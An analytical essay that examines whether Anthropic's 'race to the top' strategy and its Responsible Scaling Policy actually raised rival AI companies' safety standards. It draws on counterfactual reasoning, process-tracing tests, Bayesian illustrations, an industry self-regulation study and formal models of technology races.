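# How to judge whether Anthropic's "race to the top" has raised AI safety standards

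## The claim and the tests its authors set for it

Dario Amodei and several of his former colleagues at OpenAI founded Anthropic, an American AI company, in 2021. It makes the Claude models, which are among the most capable in the world. Its leaders believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping terrorists build a biological weapon or by escaping human control, which raises the question of why the company builds it. Part of Anthropic's answer is that by developing AI carefully and succeeding commercially, it pushes its competitors to adopt better safety practices. It calls this a "race to the top", the opposite of a race to the bottom, in which companies skimp on safety to avoid falling behind.

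Critics think Anthropic has mostly had the opposite effect. They say its main contribution has been to add another strong competitor at the frontier (the small group of companies with the most capable models), which has made everyone hurry. Both sides are making causal claims about events that happened only once, so it helps to start with exactly what Anthropic claims and what it has said would count as success.

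### The mechanisms

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay Anthropic's chief executive published in November, gives the fullest account of the claim. He describes several ways Anthropic can raise standards. It publishes the safety techniques it develops, so other companies can use them. Responsible practices attract talented people, so companies that want to hire the same people have to match those practices. Anthropic also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which should improve society's oversight of the industry by giving regulators evidence to work from.

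Amodei's most concrete example is hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a particular practice. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes exert the same kind of pressure. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised and mostly implicit.

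This story could in principle be checked, because rival companies know what the candidates they lost told them and what they changed afterwards. But Amodei names no company, practice or date, and the rivals who could confirm the story have little reason to say publicly that they improved their safety because they were losing recruits.

The strategy depends partly on commercial success, because if a careful company went bankrupt, its rivals would conclude that being careful is bad for business. Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had described the aim as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and getting AI companies to compete on safety. Amodei denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

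Amodei says the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He adds in a footnote that a company further back can still exert some pull, but less. He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly, but that its track record, including decisions that lost it revenue or part of its lead, validates the strategy overall.

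That admission makes the question harder. If a bigger lead does more to raise rivals' safety standards but also does more to accelerate AI development, then evidence that Anthropic has a lot of influence over its rivals could count for or against the claim. A rival that watches Anthropic closely enough to copy its safeguards is probably watching its product releases too.

The phrase "race to the top" is older than the policy documents that now dominate the discussion. The *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI* (2023) shows Amodei using it that July about research techniques: training a model to follow written principles, attacking one's own models to find their weaknesses, and studying what goes on inside them. Counting how many rivals have published a safety policy therefore tests only one of the channels through which Anthropic might influence them, though it is the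 easiest to observe.

### Three propositions

Amodei's own standard for the strategy is that AI should be less dangerous overall than it would have been in a world without Anthropic. This is a counterfactual, a comparison with an alternative history that nobody can observe. To get there by way of a race to the top, three things have to be true:

1. Rivals' safety standards rose.
2. Anthropic caused a material part of the rise.
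3. The gain in safety outweighs any speed-up in AI development that Anthropic also caused.

Standards can rise without Anthropic having had much to do with it, so an argument for the first does not establish the third, though people often assume it does. In July 2023 Anthropic and other leading companies made a set of voluntary safety commitments to the White House. When Anthropic (2023) published its own safety policy two months later, it acknowledged that the measures it was then applying to its released models overlapped substantially with those commitments. Crediting Anthropic's example if a rival later adopted the same measures would overlook a common cause, the government's request to all of these companies. Angry customers or a public accident could also move several companies at once.

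Even a real influence on rivals doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe would have been 10% without Anthropic, and that Anthropic's example led rivals to adopt safeguards that cut it to 8%. Suppose also that the extra competition brought dangerous capabilities forward by two years, and that losing those two years of preparation added three percentage points. The total would then be 11%, and the net effect (the risk removed by higher standards minus the risk added by faster development) would be bad. If the lost time added one point instead of three, the total would be 9% and the net effect would be good. The recruiting story could be true in both cases, so it can't show whether the net effect is good or bad.

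Conversely, Anthropic could pass Amodei's test without changing any rival's behavior, if its customers would otherwise use a less careful company's models. That would be a reason to be glad Anthropic exists, but it wouldn't be a race to the top.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it published in September 2023 and which sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. Other companies have since published similar policies under various names. The general term for these policies is "frontier safety framework".

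The RSP began as a set of if-then rules. If a model reached a capability threshold, it required the stronger safeguards of a higher AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic modelled these levels loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Originally, a program that only plays chess was ASL-1. The chatbots of 2023 were ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help much more than a search engine would. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own.

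ASL-3 required that criminals and terrorist groups be unlikely to succeed in stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also required that world-class experts try to extract seriously dangerous help from the model and fail. To avoid crossing a threshold by accident, Anthropic committed to testing its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware. It designed the tests to trigger a little before a model reached a threshold. If a model triggered them before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

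Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, no longer includes the pause commitment. It keeps capability thresholds but no longer organises its requirements by ASL. For each threshold, it sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what the whole industry would have to do to keep risk low. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

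### Anthropic's verdict on its own policy

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the RSP in February, it listed four ways it had hoped the policy would do good, which it called its "theory of change". It judged that, broadly, two had worked and two hadn't.

One of Anthropic's hopes was that making safeguards a condition of launching a model would force the company itself to build them, and it counts this as a success. To meet the ASL-3 standard, its researchers developed classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. The standard as a whole turned out to be feasible at reasonable cost.

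The race to the top was the idea that announcing an RSP would encourage other companies to introduce similar policies, which might become voluntary standards or inform the law. Anthropic also counts this as a success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, some companies built classifiers against bioweapons misuse, and California, New York and the European Union have started to require published frameworks from frontier developers.

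These are good reasons to think that standards rose in some respect. But the announcement's main evidence that Anthropic encouraged the change is that Anthropic went first and the others followed. The idea of an RSP came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. A week after Anthropic's policy appeared, METR said in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that it had been consulting with "several parties" about such policies. If those parties included OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the two companies might have published on much the same schedule without Anthropic. The order of events fits that explanation, but it also fits one in which they took METR seriously because a competitor had already adopted an RSP.

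The two hopes that failed both concerned what would happen once models became dangerous. Anthropic had expected it to be clear when a model crossed each threshold. It would then apply stricter safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice, it was unclear whether models had crossed the thresholds. Anthropic's models now pass most of its quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are also out. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but concedes that because it is uncertain itself, it has a weak case for asking others to do the same.

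Anthropic had also expected that governments would be ready to help by the time safeguards became too difficult for one company, but they weren't. It says the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, with little US federal progress on safety. The hardest safeguards were also still unachievable. Anthropic cites a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND, which rates security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

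Rivals and legislators adopted the idea of having a framework, but Anthropic was much less successful at achieving its purpose, which was joint action when a model crossed a threshold.

### Karnofsky's verdict

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the development of version 3.0. On the day of its release he published a longer and blunter assessment. He is hardly neutral, because he helped to design and then replace the policy he was assessing, and he is married to Anthropic's president, as he disclosed in 2023. But much of what he reports is unflattering to the company, which makes it more credible.

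In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gives three goals he had for RSPs. The first was to create forcing functions, meaning public targets that a company would be embarrassed to miss. The second was to test practices that regulation could later require. The third was to build more consensus and common knowledge about the risks and what might reduce them.

His verdict on forcing functions is mixed. The clearest success is resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved the same protection against chemical and biological misuse without something like the RSP, because the work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities. Even so, he is unsure whether it was worth the effort. He also worries that the policy drew attention to a few impressive information security measures and away from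 duller work that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

He thinks the policy did harm at ASL-4, the next tier up. Nobody at Anthropic could see how to meet the expected requirements in time, so declaring that a model had reached the ASL-4 threshold would have obliged the company to pause or slow down alone. This created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He felt that pressure himself, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

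A rival that faithfully copied the original RSP would also have copied that incentive, so counting the frameworks rivals adopted doesn't show that their standards rose. Showing that requires evidence about what the companies did.

Karnofsky observes that a requirement to have some RSP-like policy is a substantial part of the most promising laws that have passed or come close to passing. He has seen nothing close to a law that demands specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause under defined conditions. He reports some success on consensus, a slightly more favorable verdict than Anthropic's, but he uses a different measure. His evidence is that better scores on dangerous-capability tests have led to acknowledgements of greater risk and more investment in safeguards, and that Anthropic now publishes more about risk. Anthropic was asking whether its evidence had moved other companies and governments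 to act.

Very little of this is about competitors. Karnofsky's best evidence concerns what the RSP did inside Anthropic, and a policy could transform one company without affecting any other. He does hope for some effect on competitors. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, periodic assessments of the overall risk from its models. If rivals do the same, outsiders can compare the results and press the weaker companies to improve. He says the amount of pressure will depend on how worried people are about AI in general.

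### What they said in 2023

Goals described after the results are known deserve some suspicion, because people can misremember what they were aiming for. Most of these goals, however, were on record in 2023, before anybody could know how they would turn out. In its September 2023 announcement, Anthropic said the policy would give it a direct incentive to solve safety problems, because solving them would unlock further scaling. It also hoped that adoption across the frontier companies might create a "race to the top" dynamic. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) presented RSPs to the assembled governments as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

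There is weaker evidence that consensus was an original goal. METR did hope that RSPs would appeal both to people who feared AI and to people who thought it too early to worry, but they would be agreeing on a rule to keep going unless the tests found danger, not on how large the danger was. Anthropic's 2023 announcement doesn't mention using thresholds to persuade other companies and governments, and Karnofsky presents his three goals as how he would summarise them today. Anthropic reports that it failed to achieve consensus, so it can't fairly be accused of inventing that goal to flatter itself. But there was no agreed measure of consensus in 2023 against which to judge the results.

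The sharpest dispute over what RSPs were originally meant to do concerns pausing. Karnofsky now writes that a substantial voluntary pause, without regulation behind it, was never a core goal of RSPs. This may surprise readers of the 2023 documents. METR listed readiness to pause among the key components of a good RSP. Anthropic committed in bold type to pause whenever its scaling outpaced its safety procedures, and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, made the case in the title of *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Karnofsky himself wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that it would be extremely valuable to establish wide agreement that pausing would be right under certain conditions.

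Karnofsky's two accounts are compatible. In 2023 he valued that agreement largely because he expected it to make good regulation easier, and METR's post already allowed a developer to keep scaling if its rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, provided it openly admitted that its own scaling was no longer safe. So he is probably reporting his own aims accurately. But it was natural to think that Anthropic had committed to stop even if its rivals did not, and Karnofsky says the company is responsible for that impression. Whether the RSP fell short of its goals therefore depends on whether one judges it by its designers' aims or by what it promised in writing.

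### Two demands from critics

In *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, Steven Adler (2025) accepts that competition can make AI safer. When a model behaves badly, customers complain, the developer hurries to fix it, and once one company has a fix, the others need one too. But he objects that this pressure doesn't guarantee that every relevant developer will adopt practices that are safe enough, which he calls the adoption problem. Meta, for example, published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Adler credits Anthropic with never having claimed, as far as he knows, that the race would be enough. He proposes minimum safety practices as a remedy.

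Adler's point changes what "rivals' standards rose" ought to mean. If three companies improve a great deal and a fourth ignores them, the average rises, but the most dangerous model may be as dangerous as before. Anthropic now makes a similar argument, justifying its current policy partly on the ground that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. By that reasoning, the standards of the least careful company at the frontier matter most.

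The other demand is for criteria fixed in advance. A critic who accuses Anthropic's leadership of breaking its promises has asked the company's employees whether they can write down now what evidence would cause them to leave. The critic also asks them how likely the company's conduct so far would be if its leaders cared mostly about winning, and how likely if they were as trustworthy as they say. The critic plainly expects the answers to embarrass Anthropic, but the method is sound regardless. An observation supports a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. One would expect a published safety framework both from a company inspired by a careful rival and from a company that wanted to look responsible before the regulators arrived.

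Anthropic has met this demand only in part. It admitted that two of its four hopes had failed, which is more than most companies would do. But when Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, he gives no measure for judging when that point has been reached. METR came closest to setting a test beforehand. It thought it realistic to hope that within a few months more than one developer would have adopted "a reasonably strong initial RSP". That forecast includes a rough date, a number and a standard of quality. By Anthropic's account, the industry met at least the date and the number. But the forecast was about the industry, so it could have come true even if someone other than Anthropic had persuaded the developers.

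## Compared with what: the alternative histories

If METR or a government would have persuaded OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish safety frameworks anyway, Anthropic deserves little credit for them. Any claim about Anthropic's effect therefore depends on an often unstated assumption about what would have happened otherwise. People who argue about the race to the top often assume different alternatives.

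### Five alternatives

The most drastic alternative, and the one Amodei chose for his own test, is a world in which nobody founded Anthropic. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) applies the same test and is much less sure of the answer. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit in about August 2026. One reason was that Zarkesh no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

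Imagining a world without Anthropic also means deciding what its founders would have done instead. They might have stayed at OpenAI. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an early account by someone deciding whether to work there, describes them as people who had led safety and policy efforts at OpenAI, which suggests that OpenAI would have been more careful if it had kept them. A commenter objected that Amodei had also led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. So OpenAI would have kept some of its most safety-minded people and some of those best at making its models more capable, and these were largely the same people. Alternatively, the founders might have left anyway and scattered among Google, universities and start-ups. OpenAI would still have lost them, but there would have been no new frontier company for others to compete with or copy.

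It's also unclear whether AI would have developed more slowly without Anthropic. The early account reports an argument that OpenAI already intended to go as fast as possible, so a new competitor gave it no extra reason to hurry. Anthropic might even have slowed OpenAI down by drawing away investors and customers. But the account also mentions that Anthropic could have made investors more excited about AI in general, and people still dispute whether word of an unreleased Claude hurried OpenAI into launching ChatGPT. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic accelerated AI significantly by pushing the frontier itself, pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself, and speeding up China through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. China might have progressed about as fast without Anthropic, though, since developers there could have distilled OpenAI's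 models instead.

In a milder alternative, Anthropic remains a research group that builds no frontier models. Zarkesh writes that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research (work on making models more able). A research group could still have published safety techniques for others to use. But it couldn't have shown that a careful company can make money, and it would have had much less power to embarrass rivals by taking their recruits and customers.

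In replies to comments on the early account, its author gives some reasons why Anthropic wanted to be more than a research group. Some of its safety methods seemed to work only on large models, which would cost more than it expected philanthropists to pay, so it needed investors and revenue. It also wanted a major developer's credibility in policy debates. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, an outsider's critique, calls this "a seat at the table". A research group would have been a very different organisation from the company Anthropic became. According to *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's strategy, Anthropic raised $124 million in its first major funding round, in May 2021, and was valued at $380 billion by February 2026.

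Anthropic could also have trained large models without ever taking the lead. One commenter on the early account asked why it couldn't simply work with large models without trying to compete with OpenAI and DeepMind. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic's strategy was for a time to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. This may be the most useful comparison, because Amodei already concedes that taking the lead increases both Anthropic's influence on rivals and the acceleration of AI development. It is unclear how much smaller each effect would be if Anthropic followed instead. A follower would still affect the pace somewhat, since a leading company has less room to slow down when its competitor is two months behind than when it is two years behind.

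A fourth alternative keeps Anthropic at the frontier and removes only the RSP. Anthropic and Karnofsky in effect made this comparison when they asked what the policy had achieved. Rivals would have had no RSP to copy, but they would still have faced Anthropic's research, recruiters and products. So the RSP may have done little for the industry even if Anthropic did a lot. The effect on pace is probably small, and its direction is unclear. The policy required Anthropic to finish certain safeguards before releasing a dangerous model, but it may also have reassured staff that pushing ahead was fine as long as the tests allowed it.

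Finally, METR and governments might have promoted frameworks without Anthropic's example. METR was already promoting the idea, and governments were holding summits and collecting pledges. *Two Anthropics* comes close to this view when it raises the possibility that rivals developed their frameworks in parallel, under similar regulatory pressure. In that case the policies would have appeared at about the same time, or perhaps a few months later. But METR couldn't have provided the example of a competitor that had tried the rules on its own models and learned what following them required. We can't infer anything about speed from this alternative without also specifying whether Anthropic exists in it and how good its models are.

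### How the choice changes the verdict

Some invented numbers show how the same company can pass one comparison and fail another. Suppose that, relative to a world with no Anthropic, each version of the company changes the chance of an AI catastrophe by the following number of percentage points:

| Version of Anthropic | Risk removed by higher standards | Risk added by faster development | Net reduction in risk |
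| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader at the frontier | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Close follower | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Research group | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

On these numbers, Amodei is right that the world is safer with Anthropic than without it, and that Anthropic does more good than a research group would. A critic who says that Anthropic should have stayed behind the leaders is also right. They could keep arguing without noticing that they agree on every number in the table and are comparing Anthropic with different alternatives.

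*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long pseudonymous critique, grants that Anthropic has "probably counterfactually improved" some of its competitors' safety practices, but still calls the company's strategy deeply flawed. These judgments are compatible because the concession compares the actual past with one without Anthropic, while the criticism, which comes with proposals for what Anthropic should do differently, compares the company with a better version of itself.

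The verdict also depends on how much a lost year matters. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* recounts a discussion with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, about how likely it is that making superhuman AI safe will require a pause of ten years or more. Hatfield-Dodds put it at about 5%. The paper says that at 15% it would still be "pretty crazy" to be as focused on racing as Anthropic is, but expresses uncertainty about what would follow at 5%. So two people could agree about every release date and safeguard in the industry's history and still disagree about whether Anthropic has done good.

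People don't choose their comparisons neutrally, either. Zarkesh points out that Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of the companies that would otherwise lead, which gives it an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. Anthropic looks better the worse one thinks OpenAI would have behaved without a careful competitor. Zarkesh, who had just given up a job at Anthropic over these doubts, may be biased in the other direction.

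### Why one company's influence is hard to isolate

Even if everyone agrees on one alternative, they still have to work out what would have happened in it, and the usual methods work badly here. Researchers can test a drug by giving it to some patients and not to others, but there is only one Anthropic and one history of AI. Anthropic also has so few rivals at the frontier that a single unusual company can skew their average.

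Common causes, which are normal for industry codes of conduct, make this worse. Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they emerged only in industries that citizens and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. When the public distrusts a whole industry, every company in it has a reason to publish something reassuring, and one will publish first even if it has no influence on the others.

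A recent case involves embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to having them in autumn 2026. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. If a rival now lets in evaluators, it might be matching Anthropic, responding to the White House, or both. If Anthropic helped persuade the government to ask for these steps, then it influenced its rivals partly through the government's request, and crediting it only with changes the government didn't ask for would understate its effect.

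Companies also imitate each other. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the February 2026 revision, describes the main change as Anthropic no longer promising to withhold a potentially unsafe model if another company has already released one. Under a rule like that, a careless rival can lower Anthropic's standards. If the companies' standards change together, that alone doesn't show which company is influencing the others.

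Even the order of events can mislead, because companies act on what they expect others to do. A rival that hears Anthropic is about to publish a policy might hurry to publish first, and Anthropic would then have caused a policy that came out before its own. A company that expects a new law might adopt its requirements a year early and appear to be following the last competitor to act.

### Four tests for a causal story

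Historians and political scientists often have to explain events that happened only once. One of their methods is process tracing, in which the researcher searches a single case for the traces that a proposed cause would have left, such as memos, dates of meetings and records of who knew what. The method has four standard tests, which differ in what passing or failing them implies about a hypothesis. A researcher could use them to test, for example, the hypothesis that Anthropic's RSP led a particular rival to adopt a framework.

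A straw-in-the-wind test provides some evidence but can't settle the question. The rival publishing a framework a few months after Anthropic is evidence of this kind, because it fits both the hypothesis and most of the alternatives.

A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive (Bennett, *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, 2014). Here, the rival must have known about Anthropic's policy before it settled on its own. If its records show that the board approved a finished framework while knowing nothing of Anthropic's plans, the hypothesis fails. Passing is much weaker evidence, since a company can know about a competitor's policy and ignore it. The test depends on when the rival first heard of the policy, which could be well before September 2023 if METR or a departing employee mentioned it.

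Critics who say Anthropic sped up AI development also have to compare what happened with what would have happened without Anthropic. One argument against them is that OpenAI was already going as fast as it could, so Anthropic can't have made it go faster. It's reasonable to hold the critics to this test, but OpenAI's intention to go fast doesn't show that they fail it. A company that wants to go fast can still raise more money, move people from other projects or cut its testing short when a competitor appears.

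Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports the hypothesis. The hypothesis would pass if, for example, an internal memo showed the rival's managers proposing a framework because candidates kept turning them down for Anthropic. BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, cautions that a smoking gun doesn't rule out other explanations. The managers might have wanted a framework for some other reason and mentioned Anthropic because they thought it would persuade their boss. Failing to find a memo would weaken the hypothesis only a little, because most decisions don't leave such direct evidence.

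A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and rules out the others. Suppose the rival's records show that its leaders rejected METR's proposal, then rejected a similar request from a government, and changed their minds the week after Anthropic published its policy. If the minutes also give that policy as the reason and show that nothing else relevant had changed, that would settle the question for this rival. BetterEvaluation says such evidence is rarely available, and here it would probably take a lawsuit, a leak or a frank memoir to obtain it.

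Rival explanations don't always need to be ruled out. Collier's *2019 Addendum*, a supplement to his earlier article on process tracing, stresses that they aren't always mutually exclusive. For example, METR may have supplied the idea of a safety framework, and Anthropic may have shown that a company could adopt one and still compete. Evidence of METR's role would then not count against Anthropic's, and it would be more useful to ask how much later or weaker a rival company's framework would have been without Anthropic.

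### How far the evidence should move a belief

Probabilities make the difference between weak and strong evidence easier to see. The numbers in the two examples below are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose someone starts out thinking it 50% likely that Anthropic's example was pushing a certain rival to raise its standards. The rival then publishes a framework quickly. Say this was 80% likely if Anthropic was pushing it and 60% likely otherwise, since METR and governments were pushing too. Imagine 200 possible histories, half of them with Anthropic's influence and half without. A quick framework appears in 80 of the histories with the influence and in 60 of those without it. Anthropic's influence is therefore present in 80 of the 140 histories that match what happened:

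0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

This evidence raises the belief only from 50% to 57%, though people often treat it as the core of the case.

Now suppose that, starting again from 50%, an internal document surfaces in which the rival credits Anthropic. Companies keep these things private, so perhaps there was only a 30% chance of such a document surfacing even if Anthropic was responsible. If Anthropic wasn't responsible, the chance was just 3%. The probability that Anthropic was responsible is now 30 out of 33, or 91%. The document was improbable either way, but how far the belief should move depends on how much more likely the document was if Anthropic was responsible. That ratio is ten to one here, compared with only four to three for the quick framework.

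It would take about eight independent quick frameworks to match that one document as evidence. There are fewer than eight close rivals at the frontier, and if a single government request prompted several of them to publish, their frameworks are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

With the same numbers, the belief should fall from 50% to about 42% if nobody finds a document, and from 50% to 33% if the rival doesn't publish a framework quickly. So on these assumptions, a slow rival would have counted against Anthropic more than a quick one counts in its favor.

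People are likely to disagree most about the 60%, the chance that the rival would have published quickly without Anthropic's influence. Someone who thinks METR and governments would have got companies to publish anyway might say 75%, in which case the quick framework raises the belief only to 52%. The belief would rise to 80% for someone who thinks few companies would have bothered and puts the chance at 20%. They disagree about what the same event shows because they imagine different alternative histories.

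### What a comparison group can reveal

When enough companies are involved, researchers can do better than guess at these probabilities, as they have for the chemical industry. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) reports that the industry's American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the industry's bad reputation. Members promised to follow codes of good environmental practice, but the programme had no explicit sanctions for those that didn't.

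*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme to test two theories. The first was that the programme would make good practice normal, because companies in the same field feel pressure to become alike. Sociologists call this isomorphic pressure, and it is similar to the race to the top. The second was that, without sanctions, some companies would benefit from the improved reputation without doing the work.

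Checking only whether members polluted less after joining would not have distinguished the theories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members cut their emissions by 30% over several years while companies outside the programme cut theirs by 35%. New laws or cleaner equipment might account for all of the members' reduction. Comparing the change among members with the change among non-members removes the influences that affect both groups equally. Following the companies over time also helps if members were dirtier or cleaner than non-members to begin with.

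According to Lenox in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the study covered about 1,500 chemical companies and adjusted for the size of their plants and the kinds of products they made. The researchers found no evidence that the programme had made its members improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

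This is a reason not to treat the adoption of a code as evidence of better conduct, since Responsible Care would have looked very successful if judged by the number of companies that signed up. But it doesn't refute the race to the top, which is supposed to work through competition for staff and customers rather than membership of an association.

The same study would be hard to run on frontier AI because there are only a handful of companies, and most of them now have frameworks. Those that held out longest differ from the others in many ways besides their attitude to safety. For example, researchers could compare Meta with OpenAI during Meta's 17-month delay, but any difference might reflect their products, leaders or business models. The chemical study could also use emissions data that plants had to report to the US government whether or not their owners had joined. There is no comparable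 record of how much danger each AI company created before and after adopting a framework.

A deeper problem is that Anthropic claims to influence everybody. A comparison group has to consist of companies that the supposed cause didn't reach, and if the race to the top works as Amodei describes, there are none at the frontier. If Anthropic's example had improved companies with and without frameworks by the same amount, a comparison between the two groups would find no effect, however large the improvement was.

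Comparing practices may be more promising than comparing companies. Anthropic led on some safety practices and not on others. If its example matters, rivals should have improved more, or sooner, on the practices where it led. If they improved equally on all of them, a common cause such as public pressure becomes more likely. Anthropic might, however, have chosen to lead on practices that were easiest or already coming into use, which would weaken the comparison. But outsiders can at least check the facts it relies on, such as which company adopted a safeguard first and how long the others took.

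## What formal models of technology races predict

Economists and political scientists have built many mathematical models of companies or countries racing to develop a dangerous technology. Researchers can add a competitor to a model and see what changes, whereas they can't rerun the history of AI without Anthropic. Because the modelers choose the inputs, the models can't measure how much good or harm Anthropic has done. But they can help us work out what would have to be true for one careful company to make its rivals more careful.

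### A race where safety is only a cost

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect these probabilities, because the losers never finish building their AIs.

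A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

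s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. Extra teams make things worse because a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about how dangerous its victory would be.

Suppose instead that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile unless the leader's safety level is Δ/e or lower. With maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead lowers its safety level to 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster.

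The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. Adding teams can then lower the risk if μ is high enough, because a weak team becomes less likely to win. At low enmity, making capabilities public can also be safer than letting each team know only its own.

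An extra team that cares about safety but still trades it for victory, as the others do, has the same effect as any other added team. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that always chooses complete safety, but their rules imply what would happen if one joined and capabilities were public. If the careful team isn't the most capable, it has no effect, because its rivals can beat it without cutting their safety any further. If it leads by at least e, no rival finds it worthwhile to overtake, and it wins safely. If its lead is smaller, a rival reduces its own safety to pass it, and sometimes ends up less safe than it would have been without the careful team. So the careful team can help by winning, but its presence never makes a winning rival more careful.

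That isn't surprising, since the model has no customers, no recruits and nothing for rivals to copy. The one way left to improve other teams' behavior is to lower enmity. In the version with no information, halving enmity (e) doubles everyone's safety level, up to the maximum. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Zarkesh complains that Anthropic uses its distrust of other companies to justify pushing the frontier, which in the model's terms is a complaint about high enmity.

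### What rivals do with cheaper safety

One mechanism Amodei describes is Anthropic publishing its safety techniques, which makes safety cheaper for everyone. The political scientist Robert Trager and several co-authors have studied whether this reduces risk. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of one of their models, explains the problem using seatbelts. Drivers who feel safer may drive faster, which offsets some of the benefit. Competition strengthens this effect, called risk compensation, because a company that can build a given model more safely can also build a more powerful one at the old level of risk and use it to beat its rivals.

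Whether companies respond to a better safety technique by taking bigger risks depends on how much room they have to speed up. A company already close to the highest performance it can reach can't convert extra safety into performance, so the technique reduces risk. Safety breakthroughs may therefore help most when companies are reckless, because a company that has been holding back for safety's sake has more room to speed up.

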